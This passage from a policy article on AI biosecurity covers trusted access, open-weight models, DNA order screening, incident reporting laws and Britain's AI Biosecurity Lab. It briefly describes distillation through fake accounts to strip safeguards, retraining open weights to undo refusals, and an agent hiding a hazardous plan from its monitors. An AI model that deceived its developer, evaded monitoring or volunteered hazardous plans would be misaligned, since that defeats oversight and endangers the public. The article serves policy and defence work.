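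On the other hand, a vetted scientist is more likely to recognise a hazardous plan and usually has a biosafety committee to consult. Nobody has published a comparison of how often the restricted and less restricted versions produce such plans without being asked. A developer could test this by giving both versions the same ordinary tasks and having specialists read the results under secure conditions. In the meantime, developers could require vetted organisations to report unrequested hazardous output as a condition of access, which would burden honest users very little.

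Privacy arrangements affect who can notice these plans. Under Anthropic's new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system, business customers store their data in cloud systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. A hospital or drug company knows its own projects better than Anthropic does, so it can more easily judge whether a plan was within scope. But it may have no biosecurity specialist, and it can't see whether the model is giving similar plans to other customers.

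### Models that anyone can run

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer can refuse to host hazardous uses on its own website, but it can't see what other people generate, make them keep an output classifier switched on, or withdraw copies they have downloaded. Trusted access can't limit who uses a model that is already public. The developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data or train the model to decline certain subjects, but users can retrain the model afterwards.

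A university that runs an open-weight model for its staff can add its own classifier, scope limits and records, but a person running one at home probably won't. The developer may therefore never find out that the model writes hazardous plans without being asked, and it cannot correct copies already in circulation. This makes testing before release more important for open-weight models.

Outsiders can also get around the restrictions on closed models. Anthropic describes *distillation*, in which they use a model's answers to copy its abilities into another model, often through thousands of fake accounts. They can then release a model with some of those abilities but without the safeguards. Anthropic has made distillation harder, but only for its own models.

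### Screening DNA orders

Some plans require DNA that a laboratory must order from a supplier. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the ordered sequence with sequences of concern and checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. If the sequence matches, the supplier may ask for more information instead of refusing the order, and a scientist with an approved project can provide it.

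For an unrequested plan, the sequence check is more useful than the customer check. The hay-fever researcher would easily pass the customer check because she has a genuine university job. But if she followed the plan without recognising the hazard, a question from the supplier might be her first warning. Unlike an output classifier, the sequence check also works whether the plan came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a person.

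Screening is still largely voluntary. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework tied research funding to using suppliers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order called for it to be revised or replaced. The British government's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require checks on sensitive biotechnology products.

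Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have joined scientists in calling for a stronger rule in the United States, Hindustan Times reports. Their open letter asks for a law requiring universal screening and record-keeping by DNA suppliers and by makers of synthesis machines, which let laboratories produce DNA themselves. Congress has not passed such a law. The signatories describe screening as one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures, which is fair because it affects only people who place an order. It also moves part of the burden from AI developers to the companies that sell DNA.

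Screening DNA orders has limits even where every supplier does it. Comparing sequences with known hazards works best when they are similar, so a new design may be harder to recognise. A supplier knows its own orders but not the customer's whole project, which is one reason for keeping records. Much hazardous biology doesn't require synthetic DNA, so screening orders won't detect it, and screening can't stop a written plan from spreading.

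Google DeepMind's experimental SynthID Bio places a watermark in the sequence of a designed protein, which could help investigators trace the protein to the tool that designed it. The watermark can't help with proteins from tools that don't add one, or with a plan that uses materials found in nature.

### Whom to tell

A user who thinks a model has written a hazardous plan without being asked should tell the developer, because only the developer can correct a closed model for everyone. Anthropic says it has several channels for reports of security vulnerabilities and other problems. In the first message, the user should give the date, the product and a general description, and ask for a secure way to send the details.

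A user at a university, hospital or company should also tell the institution's biosafety officer or research-security office, which can restrict copies of the output within the institution and find out whether a colleague has already begun work. A private user has no such office and usually needs only to report the output and not share it. If the model has open weights, the user should contact the organisation that published it, which can warn other users and change the next version even though it can't recall the current one.

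Professional evaluators should agree on a reporting route before they start testing, including a deadline for the developer's reply. If the developer does nothing, they can take the finding to a government body such as UK AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes voluntary testing with both. Evaluators can publish an account once the developer has fixed the problem, but they should leave out the content of the plan.

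### What developers must report by law

The main AI laws mostly require developers to report harm, so an unrequested plan that nobody used would seldom be reportable by itself.

| Law | Main trigger for an incident report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| California's frontier-AI law, SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
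| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, under rules amended to follow California's closely | 72 hours |

In the EU, the duty applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, including those with open weights. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must also evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, whether or not an incident has occurred. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, lists chemical and biological risks among those they must assess. A developer that found its model repeatedly wrote hazardous plans without being asked would therefore have to take the finding into account, and might have to update the safety report it gives to the EU's AI Office.

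California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way this could happen. An output that only increases this risk is not a critical safety incident unless the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. An agent that wrote a hazardous plan and hid it from its monitors might meet that description, but an ordinary chatbot that put the same plan at the end of its answer would not.

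The law also gives members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that promised in its framework to investigate hazardous outputs would have to do so even for findings less serious than a critical safety incident.

A reporting rule for near misses would fill the gap. Airlines report dangerous events that injured nobody, and investigators learn from them before an accident happens. For AI models, a regulator could ask for a confidential count of plans that went beyond the assigned task and that experts confirmed were hazardous. It would not need the plans themselves. The threshold for reporting would have to be high, since the triage example shows how easily false alarms could fill such reports.

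### Whether public information needs safeguards

The companies told Relman and other testers that the outputs reflect public information. If that were generally true, the case for all these measures would be weaker. California's law partly reflects this argument, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion plainly covers a protocol copied from a textbook, but it is much less clear whether it covers a plan whose facts come from 30 different papers.

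Critics answer that a plan adds to public facts by selecting and ordering them. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, arguing that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. In its planning trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures than people with only basic internet resources. Both groups could consult public sources, so the difference presumably came from what the model did with information or from details that participants could not easily find.

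Those were written plans, and the larger laboratory trial later found no clear benefit for novices on its core tasks. So the companies could be right that a particular output would not lead to harm. But Anthropic now says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", so companies can't defend everything current models write by saying the information is already public.

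### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Most of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from the companies that built them. Public bodies have begun to develop the expertise to check it. The chemical and biological team at AISI, which includes virologists, bacteriologists and machine-learning engineers, studies what models can do and how well technical safeguards work.

In autumn 2026, Britain also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times calls the first of its kind in the world. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with it on research and seek to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models. The lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

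The lab aims to use AI to speed up research into diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Combining these aims helps because scientists who need the models for their own work will quickly notice when a safeguard blocks too much. The funding is more awkward because, if the companies provide the full amount, they will contribute twice as much as the government to a lab whose findings could delay their products. Like any outside evaluator, the lab would need the freedom to choose its own tests and publish unfavourable results.

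With that freedom, it could measure what the companies have not published, including how often the public and trusted-access versions of a model write hazardous plans without being asked, and how many of those plans the output classifiers miss.
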